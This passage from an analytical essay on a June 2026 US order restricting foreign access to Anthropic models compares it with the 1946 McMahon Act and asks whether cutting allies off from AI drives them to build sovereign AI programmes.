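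Headlines in the first week went further than this evidence supports. Hsiao (2026), in *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI*, credited the order with starting a worldwide movement. But Prospect described the ban as well timed for a movement that was already emerging, and said it strengthened the argument of advisers who were already urging governments to develop their own tools.

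Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) likewise says friction with Washington has "accelerated a broader trend" among middle powers. That is close to a claim about timing, although Chatham House was referring to wider disputes, including those over British social media rules and the tax on digital companies.

Showing that the order enlarged a programme would require a budget or chip purchase that a government approved after 12 June and had not already promised. A prime minister's speech the following week does not show this.

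### The reasons governments gave

Before June 2026, governments mostly justified their AI programmes by pointing to economic growth, better public services and national standing. The British plan, for instance, was for the country to make AI as well as use what others made. Ministers also worried about depending on foreign suppliers, and some used the word "sovereign" for that reason, but few had to explain what would happen if Washington switched off a model.

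After the order, Lecornu said that France could not rely solely on the goodwill of certain partners. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said the episode showed how vulnerable countries became when they depended too heavily on particular models. European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch". Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, said that Washington saw Europe as an enemy.

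These statements show that the order strengthened one argument for national programmes. Like Bevin's 1947 complaint about the American monopoly, they do not show that the argument was decisive. French politicians in June 2026 also had an audience to think about, since Gabriel Attal and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, rivals for the presidency, were both campaigning on the issue and France was hosting the G7 summit that week.

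Some of the strongest reactions came from people with a commercial interest. Aidan Gomez, a founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order "a massive wake-up call" in BetaKit's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*. His colleague Joelle Pineau said that Cohere was getting a lot of interest from abroad. They may well have been right, but Cohere competes with Anthropic and would have welcomed the order whether or not governments intended to change their plans.

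Mathilde Bellier, who studies American technology strategy at a French research institute, described the change more carefully, saying the order had turned a risk that worried everyone outside the United States into a reality. This matters for the causal claim because a finance minister can more easily refuse to pay for protection against something that has never happened.

### What allies did when access returned

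The British government first asked for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that officials working for Keir Starmer, then prime minister, spent days lobbying Washington, and that a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain. Attlee had received a similar answer when he appealed to Truman in 1946. Neither request for access shows that the government would have done without a programme of its own, and Starmer's government already had a plan for more computing capacity.

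The European Union behaved similarly. On 1 July, the day Fable returned, a Commission spokesman told Axios that the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos. He added that European law was not up for negotiation. The Commission had other American tools to use in the meantime, including a cybersecurity model from OpenAI.

Allies also joined American projects while Washington was restricting their access. In late June, with the order still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led scheme to secure the supply of materials and equipment for AI. In November, Britain, India, Japan, six other countries and the United States signed a further declaration under the scheme, according to UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration*. The signatories called for fewer excessive dependencies,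 but they were still cooperating with the United States.

A. J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for Cohere, described the policy to Axios as working with the American system where possible and building around it where not. On that view, a national programme is insurance against losing access, so governments would not cancel it just because access had returned for the moment.

If every plan continued unchanged after 30 June, that would be weak evidence that fear of exclusion hadn't motivated them. Eighteen days is too little time for most governments to draw up a budget or cancel one. The Commerce Department could also withdraw the models again, so even a government motivated only by fear of exclusion would have good reason to continue. A fairer test would need several years of dependable access. If governments were still paying to train their own frontier models after that, exclusion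 would look like a minor reason.

In talks in 1949, Britain offered to postpone making its own bombs in return for American ones. An ally today might similarly agree to put off training its own model in return for a copy of an American one on servers that the ally controlled. No company has an obvious reason to offer this for its most capable model, since a stolen copy could destroy its commercial advantage. But if a company did offer it and the ally still insisted on a national model, that would be good evidence that the ally wanted more than secure access.

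### Does exclusion create rivals?

The best argument that it does starts with governments' earlier plans. Several members of the G7 had discussed investing in their own AI capacity, but they assumed they would also have access to American technology. Virtual Uncle, a blog relaying reports from The Washington Post, argues that the order broke this assumption. It quotes a fellow of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, who said that the controls "changed everything".

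A data centre can run somebody else's model or train a new one, so governments could pay for computing capacity without deciding whether to compete with American companies. British ministers had similarly approved a plutonium plant in 1945 before they approved a bomb. The order came too late to affect most of these countries' decisions about paying for capacity, but it gave any government that had planned to run American models in its data centres a reason to reconsider.

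Exclusion can also create rivals in AI by giving them customers. A French bank or a Canadian hospital that loses access to an American model may pay a local company for a substitute, and the company can spend the money on training a better one. Plutonium had no such private buyers in Britain in 1946. In this respect the order was more likely to create competitors than the McMahon Act was, even if it didn't change any minister's plans.

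However, an ally that wants to build its own advanced AI may lack the means. The Economist estimates that the United States has perhaps fifteen times as much computing power as Europe, and far more under construction. It thinks many countries will conclude that they need America more than ever. An ally that can't catch up might reasonably spend its money on keeping American goodwill, as Canada did after 1945 when it chose not to build a bomb and kept its reactor staff in touch with the Americans.

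The dates and the appeals for access also count against the simple causal claim. The evidence so far better fits a change in the timing and form of governments' programmes than a change in whether they wanted them. France's choice of suppliers is the clearest case. France had wanted French companies to succeed since long before Anthropic existed, and the order made choosing one easier to defend and perhaps more urgent.

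That judgement could change. Britain decided to build the bomb about eleven months after American officials began refusing to cooperate, and November 2026 is only five months after the order. The case for the causal claim will be much stronger if an allied government that had planned only for data centres decides in 2027 to train a frontier model at public expense.

### Where the comparison breaks down

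The Act denied Britain help in making its own weapon, whereas the order cut foreigners off from a finished product in June 2026. Most of them had never expected Anthropic to teach them how to build one. A closer equivalent in the 1940s would have been Washington suddenly stopping a supply of American bombs, but no such supply existed.

AI is also a commercial export. Congress lost no export earnings when it barred shipments of plutonium, but a ban on foreign use of AI hurts American business at once. Anthropic has said that 80 per cent of its consumer use is overseas. The order also undercut an official programme, less than a year old, to sell American AI systems to allies. *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (Axios, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the strategy behind that programme evidently no longer mattered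 to decision makers. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, warned that the policy would run into other countries' growing ambitions for AI sovereignty. Businesses with this much to lose will press for any future ban to end quickly, whereas Britain had no such business lobby on its side in Washington in 1946.

Private ownership also changes the bargaining. The American government owned everything Attlee wanted, so he could ask only Truman. The British institute deals with several companies and could still test OpenAI's new model when it had no access to Anthropic's. Yet a company can be a less dependable partner than a government. Anthropic, not the Commerce Department, decided to switch off the models for everyone, and it had no treaty obligations. Rebecca Gibbons, a critic of nuclear comparisons, worries about how much a few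 chief executives now decide by themselves. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) cites two experts who argue that nuclear history has no parallel to the public release of a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve.

Developers can also publish a model openly for anyone to download and run. A country cut off from American services could then use an open model from China or elsewhere, and The Economist warned that America should not give the rest of the world a reason to team up with China. For many office tasks, an open model somewhat behind the best one would be good enough. Britain had no similar alternative in 1946, because no foreign power was giving away plutonium.

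A model that lags behind the frontier might not be good enough for cyber defence. The Economist gives the example of an attacker with version 5 of a model and a defender with version 4. If the newer version finds just one more weakness, the defender loses. Nuclear deterrence depended less on having the latest design. Britain's 1952 bomb followed a seven-year-old American design, but it could still have destroyed a city. An ally that builds a frontier model must keep rebuilding it to stay near the frontier, which makes a national AI programme much harder to sustain than Britain's bomb programme was.

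Almost every sovereign AI programme also depends on foreign chips. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that opened in Bristol in 2025, runs on about 5,400 processors from the American company Nvidia. Britain was better placed in 1946, because it kept receiving uranium after the Americans stopped sharing information. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department asserted a new power to license computing services located abroad, according to the analyst Ryan Fedasiuk in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. The rule is aimed at China, but it also places extra licensing requirements on Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. An ally that replaced American models could still need American permission for its hardware.

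The United States itself depends on Dutch machines to print the most advanced chips and on Taiwanese factories to make them. A shortage of uranium made Washington reopen talks with Britain in 1947, and the Netherlands or Taiwan might one day get similar talks, but France, Canada and India have less to withhold.

The June 2026 order lasted eighteen days, while Britain waited about twelve years for close nuclear cooperation to resume. British engineers could not put off their work for that long, but most foreign users could go back to an older model until Fable returned.
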